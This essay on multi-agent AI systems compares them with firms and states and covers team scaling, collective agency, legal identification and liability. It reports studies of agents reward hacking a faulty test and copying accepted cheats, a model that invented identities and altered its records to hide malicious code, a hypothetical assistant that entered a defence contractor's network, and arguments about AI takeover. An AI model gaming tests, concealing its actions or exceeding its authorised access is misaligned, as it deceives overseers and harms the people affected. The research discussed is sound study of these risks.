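An AI agent works from its context, the text available to it when it produces its next output. Agents can't see each other's contexts, so they can share findings only through messages, summaries or shared files. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, each agent attempts the task alone, and a final step combines the answers without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator, an agent that assigns subtasks and checks the results. In a decentralised team, all the agents exchange messages over several rounds until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but the other agents can also message one another.

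Teams of agents commonly settle disagreements by letting one agent decide or by voting, according to the survey *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (2025). Voting helps only if the voters make different mistakes. In an example from *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026), each agent is wrong 5.5% of the time, and 12% of the time all the agents simply share one answer, so adding voters can't bring the team's error rate below about 0.7%. *POIROT* (2026) also cites evidence that accuracy doesn't always rise with the number of votes. Copies of one model presumably share more blind spots than human colleagues do, so shared mistakes may limit voting more in AI teams than in human ones.

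### When a team counts as one agent

Suppose three AI agents maintain a company's software. A shared file lists the known faults, the agents' instructions set the goal, and one agent can edit the code. If the agents keep the file consistent and act on it, the team meets List and Pettit's conditions for a group agent about as well as a small firm does. If each agent instead keeps private notes that contradict the others', the team has no view about what is broken.

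The discursive dilemma doesn't depend on the voters being human, so a team of AI agents can reach contradictory conclusions by voting even if each agent is consistent. But the team can avoid this more easily than a parliament can, because an orchestrator can overrule the other agents without being unfair to them, at least if AI agents have no claim to an equal say.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns something like Dennett's test into mathematics. It counts a group as one agent if a simpler model, containing a single agent with a goal, correctly predicts what the group does. One example is a common type of learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor tries to choose actions that the critic will rate highly, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Together they behave like one agent that aims to get as much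 reward as possible, though neither part has that goal.

Testing each agent separately could miss the goal that the group is pursuing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of a termite colony, where the goal of building a mound may predict what the colony does even if it is unreasonable to attribute that goal to a single termite. A group's judgements can also differ from those of its members. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that models made more utilitarian judgements when three of them discussed moral dilemmas over several rounds than when they judged alone.

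### Agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit argues in *Hierarchical Agency* that theorists still lack good mathematics for systems in which both the whole and its parts are agents. A good theory would represent both by the same kind of object. A model in which agents vote and produce a contract fails this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory would also have to represent beliefs and goals, including one level's goals for another, such as a company's aim to make its employees more loyal, and cover conflicts, as when a company gains agency at its employees' expense.

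Existing tools do part of this. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames suit actions better than beliefs or goals. Kulveit likes active inference, an attempt to express everything about an agent as something like beliefs. He compares the situation to the time before game theory, when people knew a lot about conflict from war and gambling but few suspected that one piece of mathematics could cover both. The comparison explains why such a theory would be valuable, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

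A reviewer of Kulveit's essay offers a simple model of when two agents share an aim. Each agent chooses heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. If both toss, each may have a good reason, such as believing that the other would exploit a definite choice. But a single agent controlling both choices would never need to toss, because it could pick the pair of results it liked best. Two agents that toss therefore have individual aims but no common one. If both choose heads, they act as a single agent that wanted two heads would.

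Jørgensen and colleagues' method treats a group and its members as agents in the same sense, so it meets Kulveit's first requirement. But the method is based on their behaviour, so it doesn't show how a group's beliefs relate to its members' beliefs.

### When more agents help and when they hurt

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that the collective intelligence of coordinated AI systems may grow with the number of agents and how much they interact. In controlled tests, the effect depended heavily on the task. Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, giving teams and single agents the same total computing budget. The table shows average scores on three of their six benchmarks.

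| | Financial analysis | Repairing software | Planning in a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 35% | 52% | 57% |
| Independent team | 55% | 44% | 17% |
| Centralised team | 63% | 51% | 28% |
| Decentralised team | 61% | 49% | 33% |
| Hybrid team | 60% | 51% | 35% |

In relative terms, the results ranged from a gain of 81% for centralised teams in financial analysis to a loss of 70% for independent teams in planning. Across all six benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

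Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news while another reads company filings and a third works out how a merger would affect operations. The planning tasks came from the game Minecraft, where making a stone wall means looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting it. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check supplies that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages between the agents used up part of the budget.

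Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on a set of office tasks where the single agent scored 63%, and centralised teams did much worse on a set of command-line tasks where it scored 34%. The models tested were also much weaker than those of late 2026. If the threshold holds, better models will make teams less useful on these tasks, while making harder tasks feasible.

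These teams had at most four agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes tests of larger teams on software development. Teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per agent, and larger teams used more. Token use measures the cost of running the agents but not the quality of the software they produce.

### Short memories and lossy handoffs

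In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) argue that, in theory, a single agent that makes perfect use of its context should do at least as well as a team with the same thinking budget, because a summary can't contain more information about a task than the text it summarises. In their tests on questions that require linking several facts, single agents matched or beat teams.

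But models tend to make more mistakes as their context fills up. Anchan and Sen weigh this cost against the information lost whenever one agent hands over to another. Suppose a team has to check a ledger of $L$ transactions, each of which adds $k$ tokens to the context, and a fresh agent takes over after every transaction with a summary of $s$ tokens. Let $\lambda$ be the extra risk of error from each token of context, and $h$ the extra risk from each handoff. The team does better than a single agent if

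$$L > \frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k}.$$

The single agent's extra risk rises with every transaction, so its total grows roughly with the square of $L$, while the total cost of handoffs grows only in proportion to $L$. With Anchan and Sen's illustrative numbers, the team starts to win at 22 transactions. Handing over after every four or five transactions is better still, because it loses less information. Their model gives these chances of getting through the whole ledger without a mistake:

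| Transactions | One agent | New agent every 5 | New agent every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% | 75% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% | 5% |

Anchan and Sen then measured both effects for one model on a real ledger task. They predicted that five-step agents would beat a single agent at 20, 50 and 100 transactions. The five-step agents did so at all three sizes, with success rates within nine percentage points of the prediction.

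The gain comes from starting with a short context, so a single agent that periodically replaced its own context with a summary would get it too. Each handoff loses information, much as March and Simon noticed that reports within firms lose detail. Departments sometimes slant such reports on purpose, but AI agents lose information in summaries even when they have no reason to mislead anyone.

A team can also fail because its members don't pool what they know. In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) divided sixteen clues among AI agents so that no agent had enough to find the answer. When three agents had two clues each, the team was right 26% of the time. A team of four agents, each with four different clues, was always right when the agents reported their clues to a shared, checked table. This team of small models was right 58 percentage points more often than a model with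 nearly nine times as many parameters that worked without the table.

Human groups have a similar problem. Han cites a review of 65 studies which found that groups spend more time discussing what everyone already knows than what only one member knows. This habit makes the problem worse, but it wasn't necessary for the AI teams to fail, since leaving some clues unshared was enough.

### How cheating spreads

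Agents that read one another's work can also copy misconduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, recording each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

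When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After one warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% if the record marked it as accepted.

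Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Agents saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. Of those with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so differences between the problems may explain part of the gap between 44% and 2%.

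Vaid compares the results to research on people, who break rules more readily after seeing others break them with approval. But some of the effect occurs without a group. When Vaid merely told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. A teammate's cheat also shows an agent how to pass a test that every honest program fails.

Shared work gives cheating a way to spread in any collective, but how far it spreads also depends on the members. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Vaid notes that in another study an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which model cheats less may depend on the setting.

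### A drawing experiment

Copying can also help a group to agree. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, Auber (2026) gave 25 AI agents a shared canvas. Each agent controlled a 20-by-20-pixel square and could see the whole picture, and its only goal was to do something together with the others. At first, each drew something elaborate and justified it at length, and the whole picture was incoherent. When Auber limited how long their descriptions of the canvas could be, the agents began to converge on shared forms.

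Auber's explanation is that people can't hold a very complicated picture in mind, so they drift towards simple shapes that others can recognise and copy. The language models had no such limit until Auber imposed one. If this is right, tighter limits on a group's members can make the group more coherent. But Auber calls the experiments preliminary, and they were small because the models were expensive to run. The rules about imitating other agents changed at the same stage, so the limit on descriptions may not be the whole cause.

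### Why ten thousand agents could work together

In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for moving fluids can break down. The proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports questions about unpublished work by outside mathematicians. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work.

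According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), some groups of agents tried to prove that solutions always stay smooth, while others tried to prove the opposite. Staff encouraged them to explore different approaches, then used an AI tool to collect and share each group's best ideas. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. The whole effort was hardly one agent, since its groups pursued opposite answers and people decided where to concentrate. The group that found the proof could more plausibly be called one agent.

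The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so they did most of their work separately. OpenAI didn't report giving one agent the same budget, so the result doesn't contradict Tran and Kiela. But one agent working at the same speed would need about a century to do as much work as 10,000 agents do in 88 hours, so a team can be worth having even if it wastes much of its effort.

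A search for a proof suits a large team because one success is enough. If 500 groups each had an independent 1% chance of finding a proof, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. A job that needed 100 agents to all do their parts correctly would succeed less than 1% of the time if each was 95% reliable. Groups that use the same model are not independent, which is a good reason to push them towards different approaches.

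The team also has to recognise when it has succeeded. OpenAI used the proof checker Lean, which took another 17 hours, including translating the proof into a form Lean could check. Vaid's agents had a faulty test that accepted cheats, which helped the cheats spread.

Some jobs in which every step must be right can still suit a team. Anchan and Sen describe a system that solved a million-step version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, without error. Each agent made one move and needed only the information relevant to it, so handoffs were short. Agents also voted on every move to catch mistakes. Routing the relief lorries in the flood would be harder to divide. Each route affects the traffic on the others, so the agents would have to keep exchanging plans, and no checker could predict which road would close next.

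## Comparing AI systems with firms, states and militaries

A team of AI agents that divides up its work and pools its results looks something like a firm. List thinks a firm is already a kind of artificial intelligence. If so, centuries of experience with companies and governments could help people predict and govern AI systems. But many of the limits on firms, states and armies, and many of the ways of controlling them, come from the fact that they consist of people.

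### Artificial agents made of people

List's comparison relies on the idea that whether a system has beliefs and goals depends on how it is organised, not what it is made of. On this view, agency can run on at least three kinds of "hardware": biological in animals, electronic in robots, and social in group agents. Firms and AI systems both combine information from many sources, and need to keep their beliefs consistent and revise them when circumstances change.

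According to Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, a company also fits a standard textbook definition of an agent as something that perceives its environment and acts on it. The creatures in the title are corporations, unions, churches and governments, which keep some of their knowledge in databases and memos but most of it in the minds and skills of their members. Kuipers cites Apple's firing of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 as evidence that a large company is distinct from even its most powerful member. The firing shows that Apple was distinct from Jobs but not that it was an agent, because a few senior managers might simply have removed a rival. Kuipers accepts that the event can also be described that way.

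Kuipers denies that corporations are persons. People feel shame and guilt when others disapprove of them, and this restrains many of them even where the law doesn't apply. A company can't feel either, so it has no conscience of its own. Kuipers would rather call it a "legal agent" than a legal person.

In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) extends the comparison to states. He starts from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an artificial man, stronger but no cleverer than the people who built it. Hobbes thought groups tended to be more stupid than their members, and he wanted a state that would work even with a fool in charge. Runciman concludes that the state is superhuman in its power to act, not in its thinking. By contrast, a language model without tools may reason better than most ministers but can only produce text.

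Runciman also argues that modern states and companies resemble machines because people can reproduce their designs in places as different as Denmark and South Korea. He acknowledges that copying a state is harder than it looks, and Jackson's quasi-states are evidence of this. Copying an AI model is much easier, because the copy can do whatever the original could if it has the same tools and computers.

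### The view that neither has aims of its own

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute also compares AI with older institutions, but draws the opposite conclusion about agency. It calls large AI models, markets and bureaucracies "social technologies", or systematic ways of reorganising relations between people, and denies that any of them has intentions. On this view, a chatbot indirectly connects its user with the people who wrote its training data. These technologies all rely on summaries of a world too complicated to handle in full. A price reduces everything involved in making a pump to one number, a census reduces a village to a few columns, and a language model reduces vast amounts of text to statistical patterns.

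A fast AI planner and a slow ministry can make the same mistake because both miss whatever their summaries leave out. The essay adds that statistical models give up accuracy in rare cases to gain it in common ones, so they may serve small groups badly without any sign of it.

The denial of intentions is less convincing. Observers can often predict what a ministry will do from its aims, but nobody can identify an aim for the market for pumps. An AI system that works overnight on a software fault is more like the ministry than the market.

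In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) set aside the question of intentions. They propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, because these systems now screen job applicants and determine who gets a loan. They stress that this claim is about what the systems do and doesn't make them persons. They worry that regulators who treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure each see only part of its power.

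A system can have power without agency. A loan-scoring program, for example, may determine the outcome of thousands of applications a day without having any aim of its own. Calling the program an actor highlights its influence but could distract from the bank that chose to use it.

### Four ways to run a vaccination campaign

Suppose 50,000 people in the valley need a vaccine after the flood. It has to stay cold, and each person needs two doses four weeks apart. The table shows what might limit each kind of agent if it ran the campaign alone. The entries are hypothetical and are based on limits such agents have in other work.

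| | Deciding | Options | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI system** | Plans every route in minutes, but misses villages that aren't in its records | Can send messages and orders, but can't give an injection, and can't spend money without authority | May lose track of earlier decisions, or report that a round is complete when it isn't |
| **Logistics firm** | Sales and finance disagree about how many late deliveries to accept | Has refrigerated lorries, but can't order clinics to open | May move its lorries to a better-paying customer before the second dose |
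| **State** | Its register lists people where they were born, not where they live | Has money and legal authority, but few nurses in the valley | Local officials may ignore the order, or a new government may drop the campaign |
| **Army** | Each level of command takes time to make its own plan | Has helicopters and disciplined staff, but few nurses, and some people avoid soldiers | Works through hardship, but ministers may send it to another emergency |

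The AI system and the state would make the same mistakes if they used the same register. Faster planning would deliver the vaccine sooner, but still to the wrong villages. The firm and the army both have vehicles but might lose them for different reasons, so a contract that penalised late delivery could keep the firm on the job but would not affect the army.

The four could also work together. The ministry would provide the authority, the firm the lorries, the army the helicopters and the AI system the timetable. This would give the campaign many more options, though it would still need nurses. It might also make follow-through harder. If the campaign needed all four, and each had an independent 90% chance of staying until the second dose, there would be a 66% chance that they all stayed.

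### Where adding people stops helping

The main objection to the comparison concerns how far each kind of agent can surpass a person. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work, argues that corporations greatly outperform individuals only on work that many people can share. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. But a company the size of Microsoft that needed to win at Go in 2010 could have done little better than choose its strongest player. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against a large team who chose their moves together over the internet.

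Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, offers a simple model of this limit. The quality of each person's ideas averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and a team uses the best idea any member suggests. The team's idea then has an average quality of about 131 with ten members, 150 with a hundred and 165 with a thousand, so each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before.

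Even this overstates the team's ability, because real colleagues think alike and don't always recognise the best idea. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a human expert at first took for a mistake. If someone on a human team had suggested that move, the others would probably have rejected it.

Speed is another difference. A large insurer may settle thousands of claims a day and still take three weeks to answer a letter, because hiring more staff can only partly reduce the delays in a hierarchy. Miles thinks companies are controllable partly because they are slow enough that even governments can sometimes react in time. An AI system can handle many cases and respond quickly to each. If a lorry breaks down in the valley, the system can redo the whole timetable in seconds. But it can't bring forward the second dose, so its speed matters most in areas such as computer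 security and financial trading, where little has to happen physically between decisions.

Arbital also predicts that a superintelligent AI will run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. Today's AI teams cooperate much less well, because they lose information when one agent hands work to another, and some agents copy a teammate's cheating. Being able to copy an agent is still a great advantage, even if the copies cooperate imperfectly. A ministry may need years to train a second good dispatcher, but it can start a second copy of an AI dispatcher as soon as it has a computer to run it on. The copies would share any hidden fault, however, so the dispatchers in every district might make the same mistake on the same day.

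### When the parts can refuse

List points out that a group agent can't act unless some of its members do, whereas an AI system may need little or no human input once it is running. People make up a group agent, but they only cause an AI system to exist, much as parents do with a child.

The people inside an organisation limit what it can do to others. Tobacco companies have sometimes acted with psychopathic disregard for outsiders, in Arbital's view, but their staff would still object to a plan that would kill the staff themselves. Soldiers can likewise refuse to fire on a crowd. If an order needs twenty people, any of whom could stop it, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will refuse. Refusal is less effective in practice, because commanders can often replace those who refuse and fear can deter people from refusing, but rulers still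 have to take the possibility into account.

AI systems still depend on people in other ways. People build the chips, run the power stations and, in the valley, give the injections. But they are more like a firm's suppliers than its staff. An electricity worker who keeps a data centre running may not know what its AI systems are doing, and so see no reason to object.

Comparing AI systems with states can make it easy to overlook what happens when a state uses AI. Runciman notes that states and corporations have always been made up at least partly of people, and he worries that thinking machines could change that. A government that used AI systems to read its citizens' messages and fly its drones would need fewer willing officials and soldiers. It could do more and carry out its decisions more reliably, but its citizens would lose the protection of officials and soldiers who might refuse orders,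 which did not depend on a constitution.

### What corporations suggest about the danger of AI

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published by AI Impacts, the researcher Katja Grace uses a comparison with corporations to challenge the usual argument for worrying about AI. According to that argument, people will build goal-directed systems with superhuman abilities, the systems' goals will probably be bad for humanity, and such systems could take control of the future. Grace substitutes "corporation" for "AI system" throughout. Corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from humanity's, and they can do things that no individual can. They cause real problems, but few people expect them to end the world, so Grace concludes that the argument proves too much.

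*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that Grace chose the wrong organisations. The most powerful AI systems should pose the greatest danger, so they should be compared with the most powerful human organisations, such as the governments of the United States and China. Their record is less reassuring, since states have fought world wars and some have enough nuclear weapons to kill a large part of humanity. States with conflicting goals have also coexisted for long periods without destroying one another, but partly because each could seriously harm the other. A state with nothing to fear from its rivals would have less reason for restraint.

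Another reply is that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else combined. A company with a million employees employs roughly one in 8,000 people in the world. To grow, it has to recruit more people, each with their own interests, and coordinating them becomes harder as the company gets larger. The number of AI agents, by contrast, can grow with the supply of chips and electricity.

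Grace anticipated replies of this kind. She reasonably answers that if corporations are safe because they consist of people, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough to be dangerous, then the argument about AI should include those facts. Her comparison defeats any argument that relies only on a system having bad goals and being more capable than one person. It is much weaker against an argument based on speed, copying and independence from human staff, and it shows why researchers should measure those things. Grace thinks much depends on how much of the world's thinking AI systems do, and how much of that thinking serves their own goals.

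People have also used the analogy to argue that corporations are the real danger. In 2012, Kuipers considered the risk of an AI takeover very small and worried more that corporations would dominate people, as farmers dominate dairy cows. Arbital rejects this use of the analogy too, because the danger of corporations is not evidence that a superintelligent AI would be safe or is unlikely to exist.

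### Where one agent ends and another begins

A person has one body, so a court usually knows whom to put on trial. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a case set in 2030 in which it is much less clear who should be tried. Someone lets an AI assistant, a version of Claude, improve their home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and works with several small open-source agents and a crowd-sourced network map. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The records name a Claude agent that nobody claims, and the open-source agents no longer exist.

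The eighteen Claudes might count as one agent because they started out identical, or as eighteen because each had its own task and memory. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs to solve two identification problems. Thin identification links each action to a human who can be held responsible for it, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identification sorts the AI systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches whatever made the decision.

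An example with identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrates the need for thick identification. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, they will cooperate, and Anna will confess to everything while Betty keeps misbehaving. The law then has to punish both. Similarly, switching off an AI agent may not deter it if a thousand copies continue with the same goal.

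Companies cause a milder version of this problem. Kuipers observes that they can split, merge and own one another in ways that people can't, and that their owners can set up dummy companies to hide who is responsible. But a company normally has a charter and an entry in a public register, so it is at least legally clear which company signed a contract. Registering companies has not stopped people from hiding behind them, and a register of AI agents would have to record many more new agents, most of which might exist for only a few minutes.

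### Whether an AI system can be responsible

Knowing which agent acted doesn't settle whether it can deserve blame. List sets three conditions for that: the agent must be able to make judgements about right and wrong and act on them, have the information it needs, and have control over its choice. A dog has goals but fails the first condition.

A company can meet the first condition through procedures such as an ethics committee whose decisions bind its managers. Others can then challenge its conduct with reasons and get reasons back. List sees no barrier in principle to an AI system doing the same, though he thought in 2021 that existing systems fell short. Language models have since become much better at discussing reasons, but the condition also requires acting on them, which the model that ran Anthropic's office shop failed to do. A company that ignores its published code of ethics fails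 in the same way, so companies and AI systems are both better judged by their record of conduct than by what they say.

Toni Erskine argues that institutions such as states can have duties, but she sets a stricter standard for machines. She distinguishes human, institutional and synthetic moral agents, the last of which don't yet exist. To qualify as a synthetic moral agent, a machine would have to be able to evaluate and revise the programs that guide it. Until then, she argues, its plans remain those of its makers and operators. A system that could rewrite its own goals would be much harder to control, so developers have good reason not to build the kind of machine that Erskine would hold responsible.

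She also warns that people readily see qualities in machines that aren't there. In one military test, a many-legged robot cleared landmines by stepping on them, losing a leg each time. When it was dragging itself along on its last leg, the colonel in charge stopped the test as inhumane.

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) sorts agency by whether it is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. This gives eight types, and Fourie judges how widely people accept each one. Legal agency is the ability to create rights and duties through one's own actions, and not every legal person has it. A newborn baby is a legal person because it has rights, but it can't sign a contract.

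| | Moral agency | Legal agency |
|---|---|---|
| An individual human, such as a competent adult | Conventional | Conventional |
| A human group, such as a nation or joint authors | Contested | Contested |
| A non-human collective, such as a company | Contested | Conventional |
| A non-human individual, such as an AI system | Controversial | Controversial |

Companies have long had legal agency, though philosophers still disagree about whether they are moral agents. Fourie suggests that the law might one day give AI systems legal agency in the same way, in addition to holding their developers and users responsible. The table records only how accepted each type is, so it can't show whether this would be wise. Fourie leaves open what it would mean to punish such a system.

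### List's condition for high-stakes uses

List thinks regulators can act before these questions are settled. He proposes that they allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the system or its legal representatives are fit to be held responsible. The system or its representatives might also have to hold assets or insurance to pay for any harm. As a fallback, he would accept strict liability like that in the food industry, under which owners or operators pay for harm even if nobody was careless.

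Suppose the AI dispatcher in the valley sends a lorry the long way round, the vaccine gets too warm, and 2,000 people receive useless doses. Under strict liability, the ministry that operates the dispatcher would have to pay for replacement doses. It couldn't avoid liability by saying the route was the algorithm's decision. List also discusses a proposal to fit AI systems with an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators could find out why the system chose that route.

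This condition is practical because regulators could apply it now. For current systems, however, it relies almost entirely on the fallback. If the ministry is fully liable, a court need not decide whether the dispatcher is a moral agent or resembles a company. Liability also allows compensation without proof that anyone deserves blame. As with autonomous weapons, officials who tested the dispatcher thoroughly may have done little wrong.

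List's preferred solution, an AI system that makes sound moral decisions itself, would prevent some of these harms. Developers could program moral rules into a system, which would make its behaviour easier to check in advance, but nobody has managed to write down all the rules. Training it on examples of good decisions instead might come closer to human judgement, but its reliability would be harder to verify.

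### Companies run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues think it will not be enough to hold people liable for what AI agents do. They compare holding only people liable to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for an employee's murderous rampage but could never punish the employee. The employee knows what they are planning and can easily stop, whereas the company may have had no warning. An AI agent may likewise be the only one able to prevent what it is about to do. Arbel and colleagues therefore argue that the law should be able to penalise the agent directly, whether or not it is conscious.

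Their solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Identifiable people would own it and AI agents would run it. The owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited powers to other agents. A contract or payment would count as the A-corp's act only if it carried the certificate. Anyone could then trace the act to the human owners, which would solve the problem of thin identification.

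Thick identification would develop more gradually. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp would own both. Its managers would therefore have reason to share control only with agents with the same goals, because others might waste the money or break the law and leave the A-corp to pay. An A-corp whose managers chose badly would eventually run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to have coherent goals and to obey the law to protect their assets, even if none of the agents inside cared about obeying it.

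The design has a practical advantage in Fourie's terms because the A-corp is a company, and companies already have legal agency, while giving it to an individual AI system is controversial. The certificate would also work well for contracts and payments, where the other side can refuse to deal with an agent that doesn't have one. It would help less with break-ins, because an agent doesn't need a certificate to type a default password into someone else's router. Investigators would have to trace the intrusion another way, perhaps through records of whose computers the agent was running on.

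Penalties also deter only those who have enough to lose. Suppose an A-corp could gain $3 million by breaking the law and causing $10 million of harm, and it expects a 50% chance of being caught. If it can pay for the harm in full, its expected penalty is $5 million, so it has reason to obey. But if it owns only $1 million, the expected penalty falls to $500,000 and it has reason to break the law. Its owners could deliberately keep its assets low, as some people do with dummy companies. A rule like List's, which requires assets or insurance, would help.

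An agent that fears a penalty can also try to avoid detection. Fourie describes a UK AI Security Institute report on a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's then-unreleased model Mythos 5. The model invented several identities to try to get malicious code approved and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Nobody had threatened to fine it, but the case shows that such a system can already conceal its actions. Fines would deter an A-corp only if inspectors could see what its agents had done.

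Ordinary firms give some reason to doubt that competition would produce coherent goals. Cyert and March found that firms live for years with conflicts between departments, and badly run weaving firms near Mumbai had survived alongside better ones. A-corps might compete faster than ordinary firms, and their managers could inspect other agents more closely than a director can inspect staff. But the prediction is about an eventual equilibrium, and a great deal of harm could happen before it is reached.

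The proposal could also remove a difference between AI systems and corporations that currently benefits people. Kuipers observes that corporations have a drive to survive because those without one tend to disappear, whereas whether a robot has one depends on its design. A-corps would face the same selection as corporations. Those that kept their money and computing power would last longest, and some might do so by lobbying to change the law or by treating fines as a business expense, as Kuipers says some corporations do.
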